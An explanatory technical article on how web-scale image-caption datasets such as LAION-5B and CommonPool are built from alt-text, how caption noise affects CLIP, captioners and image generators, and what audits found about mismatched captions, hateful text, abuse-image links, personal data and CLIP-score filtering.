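# Noisy image-caption pairs in web-scale pretraining and what models learn from them

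## Where image-caption pairs come from and how models are trained on them

An image-caption pair is a picture and a piece of text that goes with it, ideally a description. Engineers use these pairs to train vision-language models, which take an image and some text and answer in text, and image generators, which take text and produce a picture. Both need a great many pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches images with texts and was trained on 400 million pairs from the internet. The largest public collections contain billions of pairs.

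Builders of web-scale datasets use whatever text already sits beside an image on a web page as its caption, because nobody writes captions by hand at that scale. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, the best hand-labeled sets available when Radford and colleagues began their work, have about 100,000 training photos each. Much of the text taken from web pages describes the image badly or not at all. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists mismatched images, boilerplate and spam among the usual faults. Caption noise means any failure of a caption to describe its image, whether the text is unrelated, incomplete or wrong.

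Training on noisy image-caption pairs spread because the resulting models work well. It is harder to tell how errors in the pairs affect the models. The effect depends partly on where the text came from and partly on what the model has to do with it during training.

### What alt-text is for

Most web captions are alt-text, which serves as a substitute for an image and is stored in the "alt" attribute of the image's HTML tag. Screen readers read it aloud for blind users, browsers show it when the image fails to load, and search engines index it. A description of the image sometimes serves these purposes, but other text often serves them better.

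WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), the reference document for HTML, says that replacing every image on a page with its alt-text should not change the page's meaning. Alt-text is therefore "a replacement for the image, not a description of the image", which can make it a poor caption. A company logo at the head of a page gets the company's name, and never the word "logo". A portrait of a president in a news story can go without any text, or can have "The President is sad" if the mood matters to the story. W3C's *Images Tutorial*, an accessibility guide from the web's main standards body, says the alt-text for a printer icon should give its function (printing the page), not its appearance. Where the nearby prose already conveys what a picture shows, the *Living Standard* says the alt-text should be empty. Dataset builders collect only non-empty alt-text, so they miss some of the best-described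 pictures on pages that follow this rule.

Search ranking also affects how people write alt-text. Google tells site owners that alt-text is the most important attribute for giving its search engine information about an image. It recommends descriptions such as "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch", which is a good caption, and warns against lists of keywords. Sellers do not always follow this advice. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of the LAION-5B dataset, traced about 140 million of the dataset's pairs to the shop platform Shopify, whose users often write alt-text with search rank in mind. One caption from a swimwear shop, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", combines a product name with a shop name, so a model trained on it learns a little about both sunglasses and branding.

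Software, rather than a person, writes a good deal of alt-text. HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how people build web pages, found in 2025 that about 8.5% of alt-texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because an authoring tool had inserted the file name. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organization, checked the home pages of a million leading sites and judged the alt-text questionable or repetitive for 13.4% of the images that had any. The choice of editing tools seems to matter a lot. On sites that run the content-management system Wagtail, the share of images with a file name as alt-text fell from 29.9% to 13.7% in a year, after its developers improved the editing tools. These figures describe the recent web, while the big training sets come from older crawls, so they are only a rough guide to how common the problem is in those sets.

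Photo-sharing sites also have noisy captions. Radford and colleagues found that many of the 100 million Flickr photos in YFCC100M had filenames like 20160716_113957.JPG as titles. When they kept only images with a title or description in natural English, about 15 million remained.

### From a shop page to a training pair

Suppose a shop called Harlow sells a raincoat online. The product photo shows a woman in the yellow raincoat on a pier, with a brown dog at her feet. The shop's software copies the listing title, "Harlow Women's Waterproof Jacket - Free Delivery", into the image's alt attribute. A paragraph under the photo says the jacket is yellow, but nothing on the page mentions the dog.

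Building a dataset starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's crawler fetches Harlow's page and stores the code, while the photo stays on the shop's server. Common Crawl also publishes metadata files, called WAT files, which include each page's image tags and are much smaller than the full captures. For the June 2026 crawl, the compressed WAT files take up 13.87 tebibytes and the compressed full captures take up 82.68 (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

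A dataset builder's program reads the WAT file, finds Harlow's image tag and copies the photo's address and alt-text. It leaves out the paragraph with the word "yellow". The program then tries to download the photo, and a large share of pairs are lost at this step. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) attempted about 40 billion downloads and obtained 16.8 billion pairs.

In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image, removed duplicates, and then discarded pairs whose image and text CLIP scored as too dissimilar. If Harlow's pair passes these checks, it becomes one row in a table, with the photo's address, the text, the image's width and height, and a similarity score. Anyone training a model downloads the photo again, and the only text that comes with it is "Harlow Women's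 Waterproof Jacket - Free Delivery".

The duplicate check can miss many duplicates because Gadre and colleagues compared addresses and texts but not the pictures. If three retailers post the same supplier photo with the same title, all three copies get through, and any mistake in that title appears three times in the dataset.

Three public collections made in this way matter most for what follows:

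- **LAION-400M**, from the German nonprofit LAION, appeared in 2021 with 400 million pairs.
- **LAION-5B** is its successor. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, started from about 50 billion candidates and kept 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of this set.
- **CommonPool** (2023) has 12.8 billion pairs. Unlike the LAION sets it comes without a CLIP filter, because it is the raw material for DataComp, a benchmark in which everyone uses the same training code and competes over which pairs to keep.

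OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train the original CLIP, but Radford and colleagues described how they collected them. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per query, so that common subjects would not greatly outnumber rare ones.

### Three roles for a caption

Gadre and colleagues point out that models with quite different training methods are all trained on the same kind of paired data. But the methods use the captions differently, and this determines what a model can learn from noisy pairs.

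CLIP learns to match the images in a batch with their captions. Harlow's listing title is good enough for this, and the words "Free Delivery" do little harm, because the title still fits a photo of a raincoat better than a photo of a cat.

Captioners and vision-language models are trained to produce the caption. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) gives the standard form, in which the model assigns a probability to each word given the image and the preceding words, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities.

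p(text | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | word 1, image) × …

Training raises this product for the caption that came with the image. The product includes every word in the caption, so a model trained on Harlow's pair is trained to write "Free Delivery" under photos of jackets. Radford and colleagues tried this approach before settling on matching. Their caption-writing model learned to recognize standard object classes three times more slowly than a simple model that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Replacing prediction with matching made the simple model four times as efficient. They attributed the difficulty of predicting exact words to the wide variety of descriptions, comments and other text that accompanies images on the web, and no model can guess its exact wording from the pixels.

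An image generator uses the caption as an instruction. The usual training method covers an image in random visual static and trains the model to recover the image with the caption as a guide. The model has to recover the whole image, including everything the caption omits. It is therefore trained to draw the pier and the dog from a caption that mentions neither, and the example doesn't train it to follow the word "yellow", which the caption also leaves out.

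Many vision-language models use an image encoder trained the way CLIP was, and then learn to write text from its output. Web captions can therefore be used at both stages of training, first as texts to match with images and later as texts to produce.

### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

CLIP's method is contrastive training: the model learns to give true pairs a higher similarity than pairs recombined from the same batch. It has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

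cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between an image's vector and its caption's vector is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When a trained CLIP model produces the vectors, this number is the pair's CLIP score.

Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities partway through training:

| | "Harlow Women's Waterproof Jacket" | "tabby cat asleep" | "red city bike" |
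|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the raincoat | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Photo of a cat | 0.05 | **0.35** | 0.10 |
| Photo of a bicycle | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.25** |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other six cells are recombined pairs. For each photo, the training program converts the row into probabilities. It multiplies every similarity by a scale factor (say 10), raises e to the result, and divides by the row's total. For the raincoat:

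e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^1.0 + e^1.5) ≈ 20.1 / 27.3 ≈ 0.74

So the model gives the right caption for the raincoat photo a probability of 74%. The cat photo gets 88% and the bicycle photo only 55%, because the bicycle photo is still too close to the jacket text. The penalty for each photo is the negative logarithm of its probability, about 0.31 for the raincoat and 0.60 for the bicycle. The program repeats the calculation down the columns, matching each text to its photo, and averages the two results. It then adjusts both encoders to lower that average, which raises the values in the diagonal cells and lowers the rest.

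Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs and learned the scale factor during training. Pairing each image with the other captions in a batch that size gives more than a billion recombined pairs. The batch probably contains other jackets, so the word "Harlow" helps the model tell this jacket from the rest, which is one way it can come to associate a brand name with a look.

The calculation treats whichever text came with the image as the right answer, without testing whether that text is true. If the raincoat image had come with the text "stainless steel garlic press", training would have pulled their vectors together just as hard.

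Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one text per category, such as "a photo of a jacket", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a bicycle", and the model computes how similar each text is to a new picture. If the similarities are 0.14, 0.27 and 0.12, the answer is "cat". Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo benchmark ImageNet, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Researchers now commonly evaluate a set of training pairs by training a CLIP model on it and measuring the model's zero-shot accuracy. This tests whether the model connects ordinary category names with the right pictures, but a model can do well on it and still have learned many odd associations about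 brands, places or people.

### Two senses in which a model can believe a caption

It is tempting to say that a model trained on bad captions believes them. The word covers two different things.

A learned association is a link between visual content and words that a model acquires in training and stores in its weights. It shows when the model gets an image with no helpful text. Text weight, or trust in text, is how strongly text in the input affects the model's answer, relative to the image. It shows when the text changes but the image stays the same.

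Suppose two hypothetical vision-language models are shown a photo of an unbranded yellow raincoat. The first was trained on thousands of listings for the brand Harlow and has learned a false association, so when a user asks what the photo shows, it wrongly answers "a Harlow jacket". Its text weight is low, so it still answers "yellow" when the user adds "This jacket is red" and asks for the color. The second model had no Harlow listings in its training data and correctly answers "a yellow raincoat", but its text weight is high, so it answers "red" when given the same false statement. Cleaning up the Harlow captions would help the first model but have no obvious effect on the second.

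### Random mismatch and regular caption error

Caption errors also come in two kinds. One is a random mismatch, where the caption is unrelated to its image, as if drawn from another pair. If a fault in Harlow's page template shifts every alt-text down by one product, the raincoat might get "Stainless steel garlic press". On another site with the same fault, a similar raincoat would get some other product's name, so knowing what the picture shows doesn't help predict the wrong text.

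The image helps predict a regular caption error, because the error recurs with the same kind of image. For example, if knitwear sellers habitually write "llama" under photographs of alpacas, a person or a model can predict the mistake from a photograph of an alpaca on a knitwear site.

A lot of real text correlates with the type of image it accompanies without describing the particular image. A camera's file name is unrelated to the subject of a photo, but such names probably appear more often with snapshots than with studio shots. Similarly, "Free Delivery" doesn't describe any particular product, but it often appears with product photos, so a captioning model could learn to write it for any image with a white background.

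Random mismatches and consistent mislabeling affect a model differently because training adds up evidence over many pairs. Random mismatches pair raincoat photos with text about garlic presses, lampshades and everything else for sale, so no single wrong text recurs often enough to have much effect. The alpaca photos, however, are all paired with the same wrong word, "llama". A CLIP model trained on enough of them would place alpaca photos close to "llama", a captioner would write "llama" under them, and an image generator would draw an alpaca when asked for a llama.

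## What audits have found in web captions

Estimates of how many web captions fail to describe their images depend on how the captions are checked. People can review a sample of pairs, a program can compare a caption's words with the objects in its image, or a model such as CLIP can score how well the caption and image match. Each method misses errors that another would catch. Some researchers have also looked for hateful, illegal or private content, which can appear even in pairs whose captions match their images.

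### Measuring mismatch

A person who looks at the Harlow photo can tell at once that "stainless steel garlic press" is the wrong text, but human rating is slow. Rating 400 randomly chosen pairs is enough to estimate the overall share of bad captions to within about five percentage points, but the sample will probably miss a kind of picture that makes up one pair in a thousand. Raters also can't check every detail from the picture, since they can see a raincoat but not whether Harlow made it. They will disagree about the listing title unless their instructions specify how much of the picture a caption has to cover.

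Object tagging scales much better. A program lists the objects it recognizes in the picture and looks for the same words in the caption. It can recognize only a fixed set of objects, and it usually requires an exact match, so a caption that says "parka" fails if the program has tagged the picture "jacket". It also doesn't check color, so "red jacket" passes for a photo of a yellow jacket.

CLIP scores allow for synonyms and give a degree of fit instead of a yes or no. But CLIP learned from web captions, so a mistake that sellers often make, such as calling an alpaca a "llama", will probably get a high score. Model scores are therefore better at finding random mismatches than common caption errors. They can also be high for a caption that repeats words printed in the picture but leaves out everything else.

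### Alt-text across the web

WebAIM's yearly survey of a million home pages uses a simpler test that ignores the pictures themselves. Its program looks for images with no alt-text, and for alt-text that is obviously poor ("image", "blank", a file name) or repeats adjacent text. The share of images with no alt-text fell from 33.6% in 2019 to 18.5% in 2025, and fell again in 2026. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* gives the 2026 figure for questionable alt-text, and Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* gives the number of images per page and the combined share of problem images.

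| | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per home page | 36.7 | 58.6 | 66.6 |
| Questionable or repetitive, among images with alt-text | 16.8% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Missing, questionable or repetitive, among all images | about half | nearly a third | over a quarter |

The 2019 column is the best guide to the big training sets, because their builders used pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. It suggests that about one alt-text in six was visibly poor, at least on the home pages of leading sites. The true share of bad captions could be lower, because alt-text that repeats a neighboring headline annoys people who use screen readers but may be a decent caption. It could also be higher, because WebAIM's program would accept alt-text that describes the wrong object, such as "stainless steel garlic press" for a photo of a raincoat.

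Dataset builders skip images without alt-text, so missing alt-text affects which pictures get in rather than adding errors. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, cite a study of 9.2 million tweets in which only 0.1% had alt-text. A dataset built from alt-text will therefore contain many product photos but few of the snapshots people post on sites like Twitter.

Google kept about 0.2% of the candidates for Conceptual Captions, its 2018 dataset of images and alt-text, while LAION kept about 12% for LAION-5B. Birhane and colleagues quote the losses at two of Google's steps: checks on the image alone removed more than 65% of candidates, and a check that compared the text with labels predicted from the image removed about 60% of the pairs that reached it. Those two steps would leave about 14%, so other checks, many of them on the text, including its grammar, sentiment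 and profanity, must account for most of the remaining losses. A caption can fail on grammar and still fit its picture, so the 0.2% reflects how strict the rules were, and the share of accurate alt-text on the web is surely larger.

### The misalignment degree

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, used object tagging to put a number on mismatch in five training sets. They believed they were the first to do so. Their procedure had four steps:

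1. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets for classification, image search and image generation. A concept is either a category name, such as "goldfish", or a noun from a test caption or prompt, such as "hat".
2. A language-processing program picked out the nouns in every training caption and reduced them to their dictionary form, so that "jackets" became "jacket". They then looked up which captions contained which concepts.
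3. RAM++, a model that tags images from a given list of words, estimated the probability that each concept appeared in each picture. They kept the tags with a probability above 0.7.
4. They counted a pair as misaligned if its caption and its picture had no concept in common.

The misalignment degree is the fraction of all pairs that are misaligned. If RAM++ tags the Harlow photo "woman", "jacket", "dog" and "pier", and the listing title contains "woman" and "jacket", the pair counts as aligned, even if the title wrongly calls the jacket red.

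| Dataset | Misaligned pairs | Misalignment degree |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (Conceptual Captions) | 0.56 million | 16.81% |
| CC-12M (a larger set with looser rules) | 2.14 million | 17.25% |
| YFCC-15M (Flickr photos) | 5.41 million | 36.48% |
| LAION-Aesthetics (LAION images picked for their looks) | 23.10 million | 14.34% |
| LAION-400M | 22.00 million | 5.31% |

More than a third of the photos in YFCC-15M share no concept with their text, even though the dataset holds only Flickr photos with text in natural English. A caption can be in natural English without describing the photo, as when someone writes "Best day of the summer" under a photo of a lake. The low figure for LAION-400M is probably due in part to CLIP-score filtering, which had already removed the pairs that fit worst.

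A good part of the 17% misalignment rate in CC-3M probably comes from the measurement. The rate is three times that of LAION-400M, even though CC-3M is the most strictly filtered set and every pair in it had already passed a similar test, Google's comparison of the text with predicted image labels. Udandarao and colleagues name three possible sources of misalignment: their need for exact word matches, mistakes by RAM++, and captions that really are noisy or irrelevant. They leave it to others to separate these.

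The misalignment degree also depends on the cutoff of 0.7, since a higher cutoff leaves fewer tags for a caption to match and so raises the degree. At 0.5, RAM++ gave a street scene dozens of tags, including "blanket" and "figure". At 0.7 it gave ten, such as "bus", "road" and "pedestrian". Udandarao and colleagues chose 0.7 because it gave better counts of how often each concept occurs, which was their main interest. Even at that cutoff, the tags for a photo of a garden pond included "image" and "picture", so the alt-text "image" would have counted as a match.

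The misalignment degree is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on caption noise. It can show that, by a crude test, the image and caption have little in common in millions of pairs. It doesn't detect captions that name one object correctly and get the rest wrong, and it doesn't distinguish random mismatches from systematic errors.

### How often a concept occurs, and how well models learn it

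The main experiment in the same work compares how often a concept occurs in a training set with how well models handle it. Udandarao and colleagues counted the pairs in which a concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. They then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators on those concepts. In all of the comparisons the results followed roughly the same rule:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

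Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test, so each tenfold increase in pairs adds about the same number of points. For example, if a model recognizes concepts with 1,000 pairs 40% of the time and concepts with 10,000 pairs 50% of the time, it should need 100,000 pairs of a concept to reach 60%. Each plotted point is an average over a group of concepts with similar counts, so a single concept can lie well off the line.

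Concepts that are common in the training data may also have more pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could explain the pattern even if frequency played no role. To check this, the team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to test images from a 200-million-pair version of LAION-400M and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy dropped a lot, but the pattern remained. The pattern also appeared in models trained on 30 million pairs of synthetic pictures and captions.

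The pattern also holds despite misaligned pairs. Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts from the pictures alone and then from the captions alone, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of the count in both cases. This test is too weak to show that mismatched captions do no harm, because the counts range over several powers of ten. If 36% of a concept's pairs were useless, as the YFCC-15M figure might suggest, its position on the logarithmic scale would move by only 0.2, a fifth of the distance between 1,000 and 10,000. A shift that small would hardly change the trend, however much the useless pairs affected the model.

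More than two-thirds of concepts occur at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tend to be rare across datasets, and the correlations in concept frequency between pairs of datasets run from 0.63 to 0.97. The team made a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the A310 aircraft and the worm snake. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on this test. Part of the gap may be due to the subject matter, since telling aircraft models apart is hard even with plenty of examples.

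Caption noise is a particular concern for rare subjects because a few people can supply most of the captions. If a dataset's 40 pictures of an unusual snake all come from one website that names the wrong species, the dataset may contain nothing to correct the error. A dataset-wide misalignment figure of 5% would not reveal such a case.

The frequency pattern also holds for people's names. Udandarao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate images of 360 public figures from the prompt "headshot of" and a name, and six participants compared the results with real photos. The likeness tended to be better for names that occurred more often in LAION-Aesthetics captions. Viewers can't tell a stranger's name from a photo, so the model must have learned these names from the text.

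### Sexual text and the words beside it

Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M soon after its release in 2021. They began with LAION's online search page, which used CLIP to find images for a typed query. Searches for ordinary words such as "Asian", "Indian", "aunty" and "big" returned pornography. These results alone don't show what is in the dataset, because they could reflect CLIP's own associations as well as LAION's captions.

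They therefore downloaded the captions and image addresses for all 414 million pairs and pulled out every caption that contained "desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), "nun" or "Latina". Then they checked whether each caption or its image address contained any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot".

| Word in caption | Captions found | Share with a listed term |
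|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These shares are probably too high. A string search for "hot" also matches "photo" and "hotel", and image addresses often contain "photo". In LAION's own labels, which CLIP assigned from the images, about 79% of the flagged "desi" pairs were marked as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the labels were unreliable, but some of those pairs may well have been harmless. They acknowledged that proper filtering needs more than string matching.

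The design does show why an overall rate can mislead. LAION had estimated that under 1% of the dataset's images were unsafe. The flagged pairs for all three words total about 25,000, or 0.006% of LAION-400M, so LAION's figure could be right even if all of them were pornographic. But a model learns about the word "Latina" mostly from the captions that contain it, so the share of unsafe images among those pairs matters more. Many of these captions may describe their images accurately. Checking each pair for a mismatch wouldn't find the problem, which is the mix of images that the word appears with across the whole dataset.

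Birhane and colleagues also found harmless images with offensive captions. Many of these captions described the image and then added a string of sexual or abusive tags. This is caption noise in the ordinary sense, and a filter that checks only the image can't detect it.

### Hateful text in a larger dataset

In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to see whether a larger collection from the same source would contain the same proportion of hateful text. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two sets, 3.2 million from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger.

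They ran the captions through pysentimiento, a language tool trained to detect misogyny and racism. It estimates the probability that a text is hateful, that it targets a person or group, and that it is aggressive. From these estimates they calculated what they called the hate content rate:

hate content rate = 100 × (captions with a probability above the cutoff) / (captions checked)

With a cutoff of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% of captions for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, a rise of about 15%. The published figure of "nearly 12%" is more cautious because it compares the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M (0.304%) with the bottom of the margin for LAION-2B-en (0.341%).

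The difference is too consistent across the files to be a sampling accident, but dataset size may not be the cause. LAION had lowered the CLIP-score threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger set, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. Another possibility is that the larger set drew more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl. Isolating the effect of size would require building small and large sets from the same pages with the same filter.

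The absolute rates depend on how pysentimiento classifies captions. It gave a 0.90 probability of hate to a caption that reads like a partisan headline about government spending and illegal immigrants, which some readers would consider hateful and others merely political. When only three captions in a thousand are flagged, one false alarm per thousand would account for a third of the total. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate, as long as the tool makes the same kinds of mistake on both.

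The team then tested whether LAION's image-based safety filter also removes hateful text. The filter gives each image a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and LAION recommended a cutoff of 0.5. Among images above the cutoff, 6.25% had captions that pysentimiento rated as probably hateful. Among images the filter treated as safe, the share was 0.24%, which Birhane and colleagues call trace amounts.

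The trace is most of the total, though, because so few images score above 0.5. If p is the share of images above the cutoff, the overall rate for hateful text gives

6.25 × p + 0.24 × (1 − p) = 0.344

which makes p about 1.7%. The "safe" images then carry roughly two-thirds of all the captions rated as hateful. Someone who filtered LAION-2B-en by image alone would keep most of its hateful text. None of this measures how a model trained on that text behaves. An image generator might link an insult with the people pictured beside it, or the captions might be too few and too varied to leave a trace.

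### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He had identified 1,008 links that led or probably led to such material. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day.

According to LAION (2024), its own filters had missed the links. To find them without opening any image, it worked with the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which keep lists of hashes for known abuse images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have the same code. In early 2023, LAION had stored hashes for the images in LAION-5B to protect against tampering, so it could compare these with the lists directly. The comparison, which also used hashes from Thiel, found 2,236 matches, including the original 1,008.

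LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It comes in two versions:

- **Re-LAION-5B-research** also leaves out pairs whose image has an unsafe score above 0.95 and whose text contains suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million pairs.
- **Re-LAION-5B-research-safe** lowers the cutoff to 0.45 to remove most sexual content, and leaves out about 176 million.

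The research version uses text and image together, as both of Birhane's teams had recommended, but here to remove illegal images rather than correct captions.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound and argues that many of the links were probably dead by then. But the figure is an upper bound only for files known to LAION's partners. The kinds of hash it used change completely if someone resizes an image or saves it again, so the search would miss altered copies, as well as any image that no organization had on its list. The number is about 0.00004% of the 5.8 billion pairs, but a rate is the wrong way to judge it because possessing even one such image is a crime in many countries.

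The cleanup doesn't change models that were trained earlier. Counting the links can't establish what those models learned, because that depends on whether an image was still online when someone downloaded the set, how many copies there were, and what else the training data contained.

### Personal data in CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal information in CommonPool. In April 2025 they tried to download a random 0.1% of it, 12.8 million pairs, but 21.4% of the links no longer worked. Anyone who downloads CommonPool now therefore gets a somewhat different dataset from the one its builders collected.

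They used software to read the text inside the images, then ran Microsoft's Presidio on that text and the captions to flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio flagged names in about 1.3 million captions. It makes many mistakes, such as treating random strings of digits as account numbers, so the team inspected flagged pairs by eye before counting them. They found credit cards with security codes, driver's licenses, passports and birth certificates.

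To estimate how many résumés of real people CommonPool contains, they searched the text in the sample's images for keywords. This gave 3,770 hits, of which they could download 3,634. After they discarded images that were illegible, clearly fake or not résumés, 805 remained. They then searched for a public profile that matched each résumé in at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year, and found one for 168 people. Since the sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, this suggests about 168,000 such résumés in total, or between 136,000 and 200,000 with the margin of error. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed résumés without the keywords and the count excluded real people without a public profile.

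Some résumés listed the writer's religion, disability or children's dates of birth. Many came from image-hosting sites, and 20 of the 168 appeared on more than one such site. The person who wrote the caption may therefore have had no connection to the person the résumé describes.

The audit team also found 142 image-caption pairs that gave someone's full name along with their religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation. Many came from news sites, and 139 included a face. These captions may be accurate, but an accurate caption is worse for privacy than a random mismatch because it ties the right name to the right face.

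It is less certain what a model does with such a pair. The Stable Diffusion experiment suggests that a model learns a person's looks better the more often the name appears, so it may learn less about a private individual with a single photo than about a celebrity. But models are most likely to memorize repeated pairs, and Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, about 700 million pairs, are duplicates. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion captions from its training data and got back almost identical copies of the training images. They note that the presence of personal data in a training set doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract it from a model.

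To protect people, CommonPool's download program blurs every face that a detector found, unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed faces in at least 100 million images. Of the 139 named photos above, 20 had no blurring.

Gadre and colleagues had earlier trained CLIP models on the blurred images and found that the models could still guess people's race and gender much better than chance. The models may have learned this from faces the blurring missed, or from hair, clothing, setting or the words of the captions. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train a model on images in which every face is hidden and see how much of the ability remains.

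## How CLIP-score filtering decides which pairs are kept

Dataset builders discard most of the image-caption pairs they find on the web. LAION and many later groups chose which pairs to keep mainly by CLIP score, a CLIP model's estimate of how well an image and its text match. This filtering takes little compute, and models trained on the remaining pairs do better on standard tests. But the CLIP model itself learned from web captions, so some bad pairs score high and some good ones score low. Filtering also removes pairs involving some people, places and languages at higher rates than others.

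### The LAION-5B pipeline

Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B from Common Crawl's image tags in five steps:

1. A language detector labeled each alt-text as English, as another language, or as having no clear language. The last group is largely short text such as product and place names.
2. About 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images.
3. The team applied LAION-400M's rules on minimum size and duplicates, and also dropped very large images and files that might be malicious.
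4. ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, scored the English pairs. A multilingual version of it scored pairs in other languages.
5. The team discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26.

The CLIP-score threshold may have removed a smaller share of LAION's 50 billion candidates than the roughly 90% that Schuhmann and colleagues attribute to this last step, because many images may have failed to download before they could be scored. In *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit of CLIP-score filtering, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) report that a ViT-B/32 score of 0.281 separates the top 30% of CommonPool, which includes only images that had already been downloaded. DataComp's builders obtained only 42% of the images they tried to download. If LAION lost links at the same rate, about 21 billion of its candidates reached the scoring step. Keeping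 30% of those would leave 6.3 billion, close to the 5.85 billion that LAION kept.

A CLIP-score threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which CLIP model produced the scores. The top 30% of CommonPool starts at 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and at 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14, so a score of 0.26 makes the cut only with ViT-L/14. LAION used the smaller model because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones when the work began, which probably made its filtering less accurate. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) found that CLIP scores agreed better with human ratings of captions when the CLIP model was larger and trained on more data.

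### Four pairs and one threshold

Take four English pairs with invented scores, and apply LAION's threshold of 0.28:

| Photo | Caption | CLIP score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a yellow raincoat | "Harlow Women's Waterproof Jacket - Free Delivery" | 0.31 | Kept, rightly |
| Woman in a yellow raincoat | "Stainless steel garlic press" | 0.09 | Dropped, rightly |
| Alpaca in a field | "Fluffy llama in a field" | 0.33 | Kept, a false positive |
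| Leather bag hanging from three poles | "Goatskin butter churn" | 0.22 | Dropped, a false negative |

The llama caption scores well because CLIP's training data included many alpaca photos captioned "llama". The churn caption is accurate, but it scores poorly because the data included few goatskin churns and the model can't match the words to the picture.

No threshold sorts all four pairs correctly, because the wrong llama caption scores higher than Harlow's title. Raising the threshold to 0.34 would remove both of those pairs. Lowering it to 0.22 would keep the churn pair, along with many mismatched pairs that score in the same range.

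### DataComp

Filtering can still be worthwhile if it removes many more bad pairs than good ones. Gadre and colleagues designed the DataComp benchmark to measure this. It varies only the choice of pairs and tests each trained CLIP model on 38 classification and retrieval tasks (retrieval means finding the right image for a text, or the right text for an image).

DataComp has four sizes, with pools from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. A training run takes 4 hours on one A100 chip at the smallest size and 81 hours on 512 A100s at the largest. The benchmark fixes the number of pairs that training uses, counting repeats. At the largest size, a model trains on the whole unfiltered pool once, or on a filtered set of 3.2 billion pairs four times.

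Results at the largest size were:

| Pairs kept | Number | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rule for English pairs | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Top 30%, and image similar to ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

The last row is DataComp-1B, the dataset that Gadre and colleagues released as their best. To build it, they sorted the images into 100,000 groups and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training photos. This gives the dataset an advantage on ImageNet, but the dataset also has the best average score. LAION's rule did better on retrieval.

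Gadre and colleagues also varied how much of the pool to keep, and keeping about 30% worked best for CLIP-score filtering. With random subsets, more data was always better, so the gain must come from which pairs the filter removes.

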